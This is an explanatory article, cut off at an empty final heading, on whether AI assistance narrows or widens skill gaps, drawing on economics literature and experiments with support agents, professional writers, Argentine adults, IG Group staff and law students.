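# Does AI assistance narrow or widen skill gaps, and whose judgment does it amplify?

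## What a skill gap is and what economists expected before 2023

With AI assistance, a person doing a task can use an AI system's suggestions, drafts or actions. For example, a support agent might read a suggested reply before answering a customer, or a programmer might accept or delete a block of generated code. People differ in how well they do such work, and since 2023 economists have run experiments to test whether AI assistance narrows or widens these differences.

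One part of the question is who gains most from AI assistance. If the weakest workers do, a firm can give beginners work that it used to reserve for experienced workers. If the strongest do, the firm has less reason to hire beginners. Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School told Charter, a publication about work, that AI which favors experienced people "might take out the lowest rungs of the labor market".

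AI assistance also affects whose judgment ends up in the work. Developers have people rank a language model's outputs and train the model to favor what those people preferred, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond describe in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), their study of a customer-support tool. A beginner who does better with AI is therefore partly relying on other people's judgment, but still needs some judgment of their own to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

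### Why economists expected the skilled to gain

For most of the computer age, the standard view was that new technology benefited educated workers. Economists speak of skill-biased technical change when a technology raises the output of educated workers by more than that of others, so that employers want relatively more of them and pay them relatively better. The idea goes back to 1974, when the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen tried to explain why the wages of Dutch workers with education beyond secondary school had risen for decades. Their numbers had grown vastly, which should have pushed their wages down. As the MIT economist David Autor recounts in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), Tinbergen described a race between technology, which keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and the education system, which keeps raising the supply. The pay gap widens whenever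 demand grows faster than supply. American history fits this rather well. The extra pay of college graduates fell in the 1970s, when enrollment surged (partly because young men could defer the Vietnam draft by enrolling), and jumped in the 1980s after the growth in college attainment stalled.

In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) found that industries where computer use grew faster also shifted faster toward skilled workers. They estimated that the spread of computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration in relative demand for such workers since 1970. The estimate rests on a correlation across industries and covers only the acceleration. Their 1998 version of the paper shows demand moving toward college graduates over the whole period from 1940 to 1996, which starts long before the office computer.

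Autor reports that between 1979 and 2017, the real weekly earnings of American men working full-time rose by 43 percent for those with a postgraduate degree and by 12 percent for those with only a four-year degree. They fell by 21 percent for men with just a high school diploma and by 25 percent for men without one. Women's earnings rose at every level of education, though very little at the bottom. Tinbergen's simple race model cannot explain falling wages, because in it technology makes everybody at least slightly more productive. Economists therefore turned to task-based models, in which computers take over the rule-bound parts of clerical and production jobs while making doctors, researchers and analysts more productive. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work that Autor cites, attribute 50 to 70 percent of the rise in earnings inequality between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016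 to this kind of automation. Weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and global trade are rival or additional explanations, and economists still argue about how much each cause contributed.

Anyone extrapolating from this record in 2022 would have expected AI to favor skilled workers again. Autor was confident that AI would continue to complement the most skilled workers, who "invent, design, research, lead, entertain, and educate". He also thought it possible that a larger share of national income would go to the owners of machines, which would raise income inequality even if the wage gaps between workers did not change.

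The same review also contains the opposite argument. Conventional software needs explicit rules, and professionals were safe from it because nobody could write down the rules for what they do. Machine learning needs no such rules because it infers patterns from examples. Autor called it a near-certainty that AI would take on mid- and high-level decisions previously made by managers and professionals, and he thought that even people with a bachelor's degree might find AI doing their main tasks. Educated workers have lost such an advantage before, since American high school graduates were an educational elite around 1900 and earned a large premium as bookkeepers and clerks, but today a high school diploma earns hardly more than no diploma. A Brookings report, *What jobs are affected by AI?*, likewise found that better-paid, better-educated workers were the most exposed to AI, although exposure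 alone does not show whether a worker will lose tasks or do them better.

Autor later made the hopeful case more precisely in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He argued that computers, which were expected to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone information, made them steeper because information is only an input to decisions, and elite experts still made the decisions. AI that helps people make decisions could let more people do some of that work.

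These forecasts were about education groups and whole occupations, while the experiments that began in 2023 mostly compare people who hold the same job. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains among the newest and weakest support agents, they said that the result contrasted "in spirit" with the studies of earlier computers. They were right to qualify the contrast, because the two kinds of study compare different groups. *AI’s Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains the danger of confusing these comparisons. AI may help weak lawyers catch up with strong ones, which reduces inequality within the profession. But if it also makes lawyers as a class more productive and leaves low-wage workers where they were, inequality across the economy rises.

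### Measuring the gap

The performance gap is the difference in measured output between stronger and weaker workers on the same task, with or without AI. Unaided skill is what a person can do on the task without AI. The performance gap can disappear without anyone's unaided skill improving, for example if everyone pastes in the same chatbot answer. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) suspect that such "passive pasting" explains some of the gains that weaker workers make on simple tasks.

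*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured people's performance with AI separately from their ability without it. The researchers gave 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, an email from a fictional boss. To answer it, participants had to work through several sources of information, diagnose a business problem and propose a remedy. Some had an AI assistant and some did not. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI, which tested what they could do alone, though only immediately after the task. The researchers compared people by education, and recruited them outside firms because an employer's hiring has already removed most of the educational differences among its staff.

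The study was a randomized trial, meaning that chance decided who got the assistant. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in talent, effort and everything else, so a difference in their results must come from the AI. Firms seldom assign tools at random, but many introduce them team by team, and researchers can use this staggered rollout as a substitute. They take the change in output among workers who have just received the tool and subtract the change over the same months among workers still waiting for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method, which assumes that the early teams would otherwise have developed like the late ones. It gives a wrong estimate if, say, managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving.

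Scores on a business email have no natural unit, so researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores in a comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one SD lifts a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 84 percent of it. Cruces and colleagues used the spread among less educated participants without AI as their unit. Without the assistant, the better educated led by 0.548 SD. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the better educated by 0.834 SD. The remaining gap was 0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242, or about 0.14 SD, so roughly three-quarters of the gap closed. The choice of comparison group matters when comparing studies, because a ten-point gain is one SD in a group with an SD of ten points but half an SD in a group with twice that spread.

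Even with a clean trial and a sensible unit, the choice of measure can settle the answer. Take two workers whose output is easy to count:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker | 40 units | 56 units | +16 (40%) |
| Stronger worker | 80 units | 100 units | +20 (25%) |
| Difference | 40 | 44 | widens |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | narrows |

Both descriptions are correct, because the stronger worker added more units while the weaker one added more relative to where they started. If the weaker worker gains 16 units, any gain between 16 and 32 for the stronger one widens the difference and narrows the ratio. Someone paid by the unit will care about the difference, while economists who track pay by education mostly work with ratios.

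So when weaker workers gain more in percentage terms, the ratio narrows, but a reader needs the starting levels to know whether the difference does too. Sometimes rough levels are enough. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which the lower half improved by 31 percent with AI and the upper half by 11 percent. The difference also shrinks unless the upper half's starting scores were more than 2.8 times the lower half's, which is hard to imagine among people hired by the same firm.

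A study's result also depends on which output it counts. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment, professionals did short writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. According to Autor's lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people with low initial grades gained one to two points, while people with high initial grades kept their level, and both groups saved about ten minutes. Counting only grades would miss the time that the stronger writers saved.

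### How a study can show narrowing that is not there

A single test score reflects both skill and luck. If workers are sorted by one score, the bottom group will include some able people who had a bad day, and the top group will include some ordinary people who had a good one. Their luck will probably be different on the next test, so the bottom group's average will tend to rise and the top group's will tend to fall. This narrows the gap even if nobody's skill has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. A researcher who gives everyone AI between the two tests and has no control group will credit the AI with all of the narrowing.

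Noy and Zhang's control group shows how large the effect can be. Among people who never had ChatGPT, each point of difference on the first task corresponded to only 0.41 points on the second, by the figures that Autor reproduces. Among those who had it for the second task, the figure was 0.14, so ChatGPT cut the remaining gap by two-thirds. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the cut as 86 percent. More than half of the original gap disappeared without ChatGPT, partly through luck and partly because the two tasks differed.

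The consultants' 31 and 11 percent are weaker evidence on this point. Both figures come from AI users alone and compare their marks on the main task with their marks on the assessment that sorted them into halves, so some of the contrast is probably regression to the mean. Researchers can address this by sorting the control group in the same way and comparing the two groups, or by sorting on something more stable than one score, as Cruces and colleagues did with education. Noise can also hide part of a real difference in how much strong and weak workers gain relative to a control group, because inaccurate sorting mixes them together.

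A test's maximum score can also hide a widening gap. Suppose a test stops at 100 points, and AI lifts a weak worker from 60 to 85 and a strong one from 95 to what would have been 130. The real gap grows from 35 to 45, but the measured gap falls from 35 to 15. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) treats ceilings and regression to the mean together, because both can bring a class's top marks closer to the rest even when no student has used AI. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that switching users to a better AI model helped the weaker ones most, and suggests this was because the strong were already close to the best attainable result. If the task itself has such a limit, the narrowing is real, but it may not carry over to harder work. Over 70 percent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues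 reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, where capable people may have had little room to improve. Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect and found that scores with AI were still widely spread and that far from everyone reached full marks.

Most of these studies rely on human graders, who respond to polish. Chatbots polish everyone's writing, which helps weak writers most, whether or not their reasoning has improved. In the consulting experiment, graders found AI users' answers to a case designed to mislead the AI more coherent even when they were wrong, according to Business Data Solutions' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study. Graders may also respond to length. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) describes 38 children who wrote stories with and without an AI system that supplied keywords and pictures. Without it, the younger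 children wrote 152 characters on average and the older ones 208, and longer stories got much better marks. With it, the averages were 240 and 259. The younger children wrote all of the extra text themselves, but according to the paper, the experts may have been rewarding quantity to some extent. Marking content and writing separately helps with this problem. Cruces and colleagues did so, and the gap between education groups narrowed on both marks.

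Polished AI output misleads workers as well as graders. Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI output instead of rejecting or correcting it. Its counterpart, error detection, is the share of wrong outputs that a person notices and rejects. Harvard Business School reports that on the misleading case, 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, against 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4. Many accepted the model's plausible analysis and reached the wrong conclusion. They may not have lost any skill, since over-reliance is a failure to check at the time, and the same people might have solved the case without the tool. A short introduction to using GPT-4 well did not prevent these errors, and 60 percent of the group that received one got the right answer.

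## Customer support, 2020 to 2023: the newest and weakest agents gained most

The consultants worked on test cases, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed support agents at their ordinary jobs, answering technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Their data cover 5,172 agents, most in the Philippines, and about three million chats. A typical chat took 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent working out what was wrong. Agents vary widely in how well they do this. The best ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Many agents are also new, since by industry estimates 60 percent of contact-center staff leave every year.

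The AI assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, that a separate AI company had adapted for support work. During a chat, it showed the agent suggested replies and links to the software company's technical documentation. The customer saw neither, and the agent could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply. The assistant showed nothing on topics with too little training data.

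The software company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people gave these sessions, so the rollout was slow. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service, so some agents had the assistant months before their teammates did. In the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5 percent in October 2020 to 70 percent in January 2021. The researchers used these gaps in timing to estimate the assistant's effect.

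### Who gained, and by how much

The main outcome was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. Access to the assistant raised it by about 15 percent, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once, while the share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed on average.

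To compare strong and weak agents, the researchers ranked everyone on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months. The weakest fifth resolved 0.5 more problems per hour, a gain of 36 percent, which implies that they started at about 1.4. The strongest fifth showed no significant change, so the gap narrowed both as a difference and as a ratio. Sorting by experience gave much the same result. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Overall, the researchers put the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents at about 30 percent. (The November 2023 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had 34 percent, and 14 percent for the average agent.)

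The strongest agents worked slightly faster, but they solved a slightly lower share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The researchers suspect that the suggestions distracted these agents, or led them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

New agents also learned the job faster with the assistant. Those without it began at about 1.8 resolutions per hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five. On many of the measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. New agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit.

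Managers decided who got the assistant first, and they seem to have favored better agents. Those who got it were already resolving 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The average gain is 24 percent without adjusting for this, and 15 percent after the researchers account for differences between individual agents and for their experience. They also predicted each agent's start date from the date when the first person on the team got access, which reduces the influence of managers' choices, and found a larger effect of 0.55 resolutions per hour. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents could have provided a cleaner test, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot's AI users with all other agents and found similar gains.

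Regression to the mean could also account for part of the contrast between strong and weak agents, because the researchers sorted them by past performance. The researchers answer that even the strong agents' output rose once they had the assistant, so regression does not explain everything. The result by experience is safer, because length of service does not depend on luck.

### How the best agents' habits reached the rest

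Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best agents' practices to others. The AI company trained GPT-3 further on a large set of past chats, labeled with outcomes such as how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could then pick up habits that nobody had written down, such as when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer. Further training, similar to the use of human rankings in general chatbots, favored replies that were empathetic and pointed to the right documentation. New agents with an unfamiliar problem therefore saw something close to what a good colleague would have written, while top agents mostly saw advice they already followed.

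If this is right, agents who followed more of the suggestions should have gained more, and they did. The average agent followed 38 percent of them. Productivity rose about 10 percent among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month, and almost 25 percent among the fifth who followed the most. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed more may also have differed in other ways.

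Strong and weak agents also began to write more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between their messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the assistant and stayed flat among those without it. That is a sizable shift, given that an agent's own messages from one month to the next scored only 0.67 before the assistant arrived. Weaker agents changed their writing more than strong ones. But customers' problems also shape what agents write, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Agents' English also became more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, so some of what spread was probably American phrasing rather than skill at diagnosing software problems.

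The assistant shortened chats most on moderately rare topics, which better phrasing cannot easily explain. Chats about payroll, taxes and account access, which made up half of the total, became about 10 percent shorter. Chats on moderately rare topics became 14 percent shorter, and those on the rarest topics 11 percent. An individual agent seldom sees a moderately rare problem, but thousands of agents together see it often enough for a model to learn from them. Among topics that were equally common overall, the assistant shortened chats by 15 percent on those a given agent knew least and by 10 percent on those the agent knew best. This comparison is the most convincing evidence that the assistant supplied missing experience, since better English or faster typing should help about equally on every topic.

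Software outages let the researchers test agents' unaided skill. When the assistant stopped working for minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement grew with time and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, which is consistent with their having learned by trying the suggestions on customers. But outages were rare, and the researchers knew only how long each of these chats lasted, so some of the quick ones may have left the problem unsolved. In other occupations, people who did better work with AI have not always become more skilled at working without it.

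### Later studies of support work

All of this evidence comes from one company with a fairly stable product and a model that is now very old. Later studies have mostly confirmed that newer and weaker agents gain more. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarizes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, who followed 138 agents through more than 250,000 chats. With AI suggestions, agents replied 22 percent faster on average, and the researchers estimated that a brand-new agent would reply 70 percent faster. They estimated that the assistant was equivalent to nearly five months of experience, close to the head start in the earlier study. The suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who complained repeatedly about the same thing, such as late deliveries, because better messages could not fix the underlying problem.

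The largest randomized test took place in early 2024 at Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom received an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access shortened chats by about 1 percent and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but did not change how often customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba had not changed its rules on what agents could offer, so agents could explain a refused refund more pleasantly but still could not grant it.

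The average effects were small, but they varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by an estimated 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also returned slightly more often. Among agents with the assistant, the ratings gap between these two groups shrank by about half. The best agents used the assistant less than the weakest did, and Ni and colleagues found no sign that the best agents trusted bad suggestions more. Instead, they seem to have started multitasking more. When they used the assistant, they spent longer in other customers' chats and answered more slowly in the later stages of each conversation.

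The estimates for the lowest and highest fifths may be too large, though. Among agents with the assistant, ratings in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80 points. If the assistant caused all of that rise, similar agents without it did not improve at all. Ratings in the highest fifth fell by only 0.16 points, so an effect of minus 0.28 would mean that the best agents without the assistant improved. Regression to the mean would instead raise the lowest ratings and lower the highest, even without the assistant. The estimates may therefore include some of this regression, even though agents got the assistant at random.

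Agents can benefit from AI without seeing it. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied about 150 agents at the call center of a European financial company. Their trainers used to prepare coaching sessions by listening to three calls per agent. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began to receive an automatic analysis of every call. Handling time fell by 17 percent among agents with short tenure and 7 percent among those with long tenure. No AI helped them during calls, so this was a gain in unaided skill, and the judgment they received came from their trainers, who were former agents. With only five teams, it is hard to rule out that something else changed in those two.

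AI can also widen the skill gap in similar work when it is used differently. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. This left the human sales agents with the harder customers, and the less skilled agents took longer with them.

Alibaba went further in August 2024 and let an AI system answer some standard questions on its own under workers' supervision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analyzed a randomized trial with 647 workers. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the ones the AI handled. Workers rescued the chat when the AI hit a technical problem it could not solve. When the system called them in because the customer was already upset, they did worse and put in less effort, sending fewer messages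 and proposing fewer solutions. Chats went better when workers stepped in early on their own initiative. These workers now also had to notice when a conversation was going wrong, which is a different skill from choosing among suggested replies.

### Who pays the best agents for their knowledge

At the software company, the assistant amplified the judgment of the top agents, though the AI company chose what counted as a good chat. The top agents got little in return. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets, such as chats per hour, made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Helping weak agents meet their targets raises their bonuses, at least until managers raise the targets, but it does little for agents who were already meeting them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2023 that top workers generally receive no pay for their contribution to the training data, and MIT News reported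 that WIRED had asked whether they should. The company could also have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours, so agents may have helped train a system that reduces the need for them.

There is also a practical reason to pay top agents. They followed the suggestions more and more over time, as other agents did, even though the quality of their chats slipped. Those chats go back into the training data. If the best agents mostly send what the assistant proposes, later versions will learn largely from earlier ones and will have few examples of how to solve a new problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline across versions during their study, since agents who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones. But the study was short, and the product changed little. One manager told them that some contact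 centers already ask skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones, which at least makes teaching the system a recognized part of the job.

Workers may also hold back what they know. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed American workers a video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that employers can train such systems on records of their employees' work. A later version of the experiment, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for letting a system like an AI company's learn from their past survey answers. In the informed group, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Survey answers are a limited stand-in for professional expertise, and support agents whose chats are all recorded have fewer ways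 to withhold theirs, though they could still stop looking for better answers.

Most workers Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell their own data, but the researchers' economic model suggests they could gain less from this than they hope. If two agents' chats teach a system the same things, the employer needs only one set and can make the agents compete on price. In the extreme case, where everyone's data are interchangeable, workers get none of the gains from AI. If workers bargain as a group, the employer cannot do this, and in the model both sides end up better off than without AI. The model leaves out disputes within the group, which seem likely when some members' chats are worth far more than others'.

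Any such payment also requires knowing who contributed what. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, argue that whether this can be known depends on where a system stores a worker's contribution and how it has transformed it. A saved example can carry its writer's name and be deleted when that person leaves, but one agent's influence is much harder to trace in a model trained on a huge number of chats. They therefore propose recording the source of each contribution when a worker makes it, because the system's design may have made contributions impossible to separate by the time a dispute arises.

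## Writing and general office tasks, 2023 to 2026: how much of the gap closes

The support assistant had learned from chats by the company's best agents. Most office workers who tried AI in early 2023 had only a general chatbot, with no information about their employer or its customers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested how such a chatbot affects ordinary professional writing. They recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote two pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each taking 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. Experienced people from the same occupations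 graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

Between the two pieces, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it for the second piece. The others signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that registration took both groups about the same time and effort. Four-fifths of the first group used ChatGPT on the second piece. The whole group averaged 17 minutes on that piece, compared with 27 in the control group, and its average grade was 4.5 instead of 3.8. Because 10 to 20 percent of the control group also used ChatGPT, the effect of using it was probably larger than these differences.

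### Better writing without better writers

Grades rose most for the weaker writers. In the ChatGPT group, writers who scored one point higher than others on the first piece scored only 0.14 points higher on the second, on average, compared with 0.41 points in the control group. ChatGPT may have helped the weaker writers write better, but the link between the two grades would also weaken if everyone simply handed in ChatGPT's text, because the second grade would then depend on the model and luck rather than on the writer.

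Most people in the ChatGPT group submitted its output with little or no editing. Thirty-three percent said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53 percent said they had edited, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting, and most of the changes were trivial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who edited for longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders score some raw ChatGPT answers, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no better than those.

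A rough calculation supports this. About a fifth of the ChatGPT group did not use it, and the choice was unrelated to their first grade. If these people kept the control group's 0.41 link between first and second grades, and the link disappeared entirely for everyone else, the group as a whole would show about 0.08, which is within the margin of error of the 0.14 that Noy and Zhang measured. The result gives no reason to think that anyone's unaided skill improved. An employer who needs press releases may not mind how they were written, but could presumably have obtained much the same text without the writer.

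The tasks suited this way of working because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, and participants could describe them to ChatGPT in a short prompt. They did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, 34 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, against 18 percent of the control group, but users rated its usefulness there at 3.7 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because their writing depended on knowledge of customers or products that ChatGPT did not have.

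### One business problem, two education groups

In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues set a task that required more thought and supplied a better model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to answer three questions about what was going wrong and then propose a solution. Good answers earned up to about $18 in supermarket vouchers for about twenty minutes of work, roughly fifteen times the hourly minimum wage in Argentina. The researchers classed people as less educated if they had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of any further degree, and as more educated if they had completed more than half.

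About three-quarters of the gap between the more and less educated groups closed, and the sample is too small to tell whether the remaining 0.139 SD is real. Less educated people with the assistant also did far better than more educated people without it. Without AI, 49.5 percent of the less educated and 64.7 percent of the more educated identified the root cause of the problem in their answers. With AI, 84.1 and 88.1 percent did. Speed was the only measure on which the gap did not narrow. The more educated saved about a minute and a half and the less educated saved one minute, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

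The maximum score of 10 explains little of this narrowing. With AI, 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10. The limit may have hidden a little of the more educated group's remaining lead, but the great majority of participants scored lower. An independent researcher also compared the answers in pairs and turned the results into chess-style ratings, which have no maximum, and found a similar narrowing.

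The main grader, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, might have favored text written by another OpenAI model. But two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their grades correlated with the model's at above 0.9. Grades from Anthropic and Google models also showed nearly the same narrowing, so the choice of grader probably made little difference.

Participants relied on the assistant about as heavily as Noy and Zhang's participants had relied on ChatGPT. Among those who used it, 70 percent of the less educated and 60 percent of the more educated pasted its text into their answer in full. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task. The number of parts a person asked about accounts for 42 percent of the variation in users' scores, far more than anything else the researchers measured in the chat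 logs. This helps explain why so much of the gap closed, since asking the assistant about every part of an email takes little education. More educated people gave somewhat more detailed instructions and more often mixed the assistant's text with their own, which may explain the small lead they kept. These are correlations, though, and people who ask about every part of a task may also be more careful in other ways.

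### What remained when the assistant was gone

The follow-up without AI consisted of one open question and two multiple-choice questions. In the control group, the more educated led by 0.300 SD. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, despite how much they had pasted. Having had access raised the scores of the less educated by 0.171 SD and those of the more educated by 0.071 SD, but only the first gain is statistically significant. Among people who had had the assistant, the more educated led by 0.200 SD. The drop from 0.300 is well within what chance could produce, so the experiment does not show that the gap in unaided performance narrowed.

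Even the gain among less educated participants may reflect little learning. It came entirely from the open question, which asked for the root cause of the problem, and many participants had just seen the assistant's answer to that question. On the multiple-choice questions, one about the chart and one about a fact from the report, participants in both groups who had been given the assistant scored slightly lower, though not significantly. Some people seem to have remembered the conclusion without taking in more of the material. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this reason. They did not give participants a new problem to solve alone, and they tested them within minutes.

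Time spent on the task was closely related to how much people retained. Cruces and colleagues looked at participants who had asked the assistant for help with an above-average share of the task, and split them by how long they worked. The faster and slower groups did about equally well with AI, at 1.97 and 1.88 SD, but without it the faster group scored only 0.07 SD and the slower group 0.73. The participants were not assigned to work quickly or slowly, so diligent people may have retained more for other reasons. Still, the comparison confirms that a good answer written with AI is very weak evidence of what its author understood.

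### Investment articles at IG Group

Pasting the AI's draft works when the draft is already good. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied writing that needed more from the person. They asked 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading company, to produce articles about investing for its website. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles for a living. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who did not write articles but knew roughly what the analysts did. The other 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technology specialists, with no background in marketing or writing.

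Participants first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Chance decided who could use an AI tool that IG had built for its own staff. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives graded both stages from 1 to 5. These are the average results, with the technology specialists' grade for writing as given by Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*:

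| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

In planning, the technology specialists trailed the analysts by 0.80 points without AI but by only 0.07 with it. In writing, they were still 0.54 points behind with AI, and their grades were essentially the same as those of technology specialists who wrote without it. The marketing specialists, however, wrote about as well as the analysts when both had AI.

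AI did make people much faster. Rand reports that planning took 23 minutes on average with AI and 63 without, and writing took 22 minutes instead of 87. If the technology specialists saved anything like this much time, they became several times more productive, even though the quality of their articles stayed the same and did not catch up.

The researchers interviewed participants to find out why the technology specialists fell short. Candelon and study co-author Iavor Bojinov (2026) report in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that many of these specialists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut what they saw as marketing spin, made articles too short to rank well in search engines, and deleted lines inviting readers to do something, such as open an account. These edits often made the AI's draft worse. One data scientist admitted to not understanding the AI's catchy openings: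 "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists had never written such an article either, but they knew what one should achieve and could tell which parts of the draft to keep.

Harvard Business Review also reports that many technology specialists pasted in the AI's suggestions. That doesn't fit easily with the explanation that their edits did harm. Someone who pastes in the AI's draft should get the grade that draft deserves, or as Bojinov told Charter, people outside their field "are just performing at the baseline of the model". So the technology specialists may have spoiled good drafts, or the drafts may have been mediocre and the marketing specialists may have improved them. Grading some unedited drafts, as Noy and Zhang did, would separate the two explanations. The marketing specialists' judgment made the difference in both cases, but only in the first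 would the technology specialists have done better to leave the text alone.

The samples were also very small. The 12 analysts were split between working with and without AI, so each of their averages comes from a handful of people, and the near-tie between analysts and marketing specialists could hide a real difference in either direction. The result for the technology specialists is somewhat more reliable because there were 40 of them. But the graders judged articles by IG's own idea of a good web page, and some readers may share the data scientists' preference for plain pages.

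### A contract and a client memo

A trial with law students found a similar contrast between two kinds of drafting. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2024), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had sixty students at the University of Minnesota each do four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work without knowing which pieces were done with GPT-4. It saved a lot of time on every task but hardly changed the average grade.

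GPT-4 helped most with a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter, for which the students received the main terms in advance. Students who did poorly on their unaided work gained much more on the contract than the strong students did. GPT-4 helped least with a memo, based on four court judgments, advising a manufacturer whether to put an allergen warning on a product. Grades for the memo were slightly lower with GPT-4, and even the weak students gained almost nothing.

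The researchers sorted students by their grades on other tasks, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates how much the weak students gained on the contract. But the same effect should also have raised their memo grades, which did not rise much. The contrast between the two tasks is therefore more convincing than the size of the gain on either.

The students were also good at identifying the tasks on which GPT-4 improved the work. Gilbert + Tobin goes too far in concluding that lawyers can be trusted to know when to rely on their own brains. Error detection means finding the mistake in a particular memo, which is much harder than recognizing that a chatbot is better at contracts than at memos.

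### When the writer has to judge the draft

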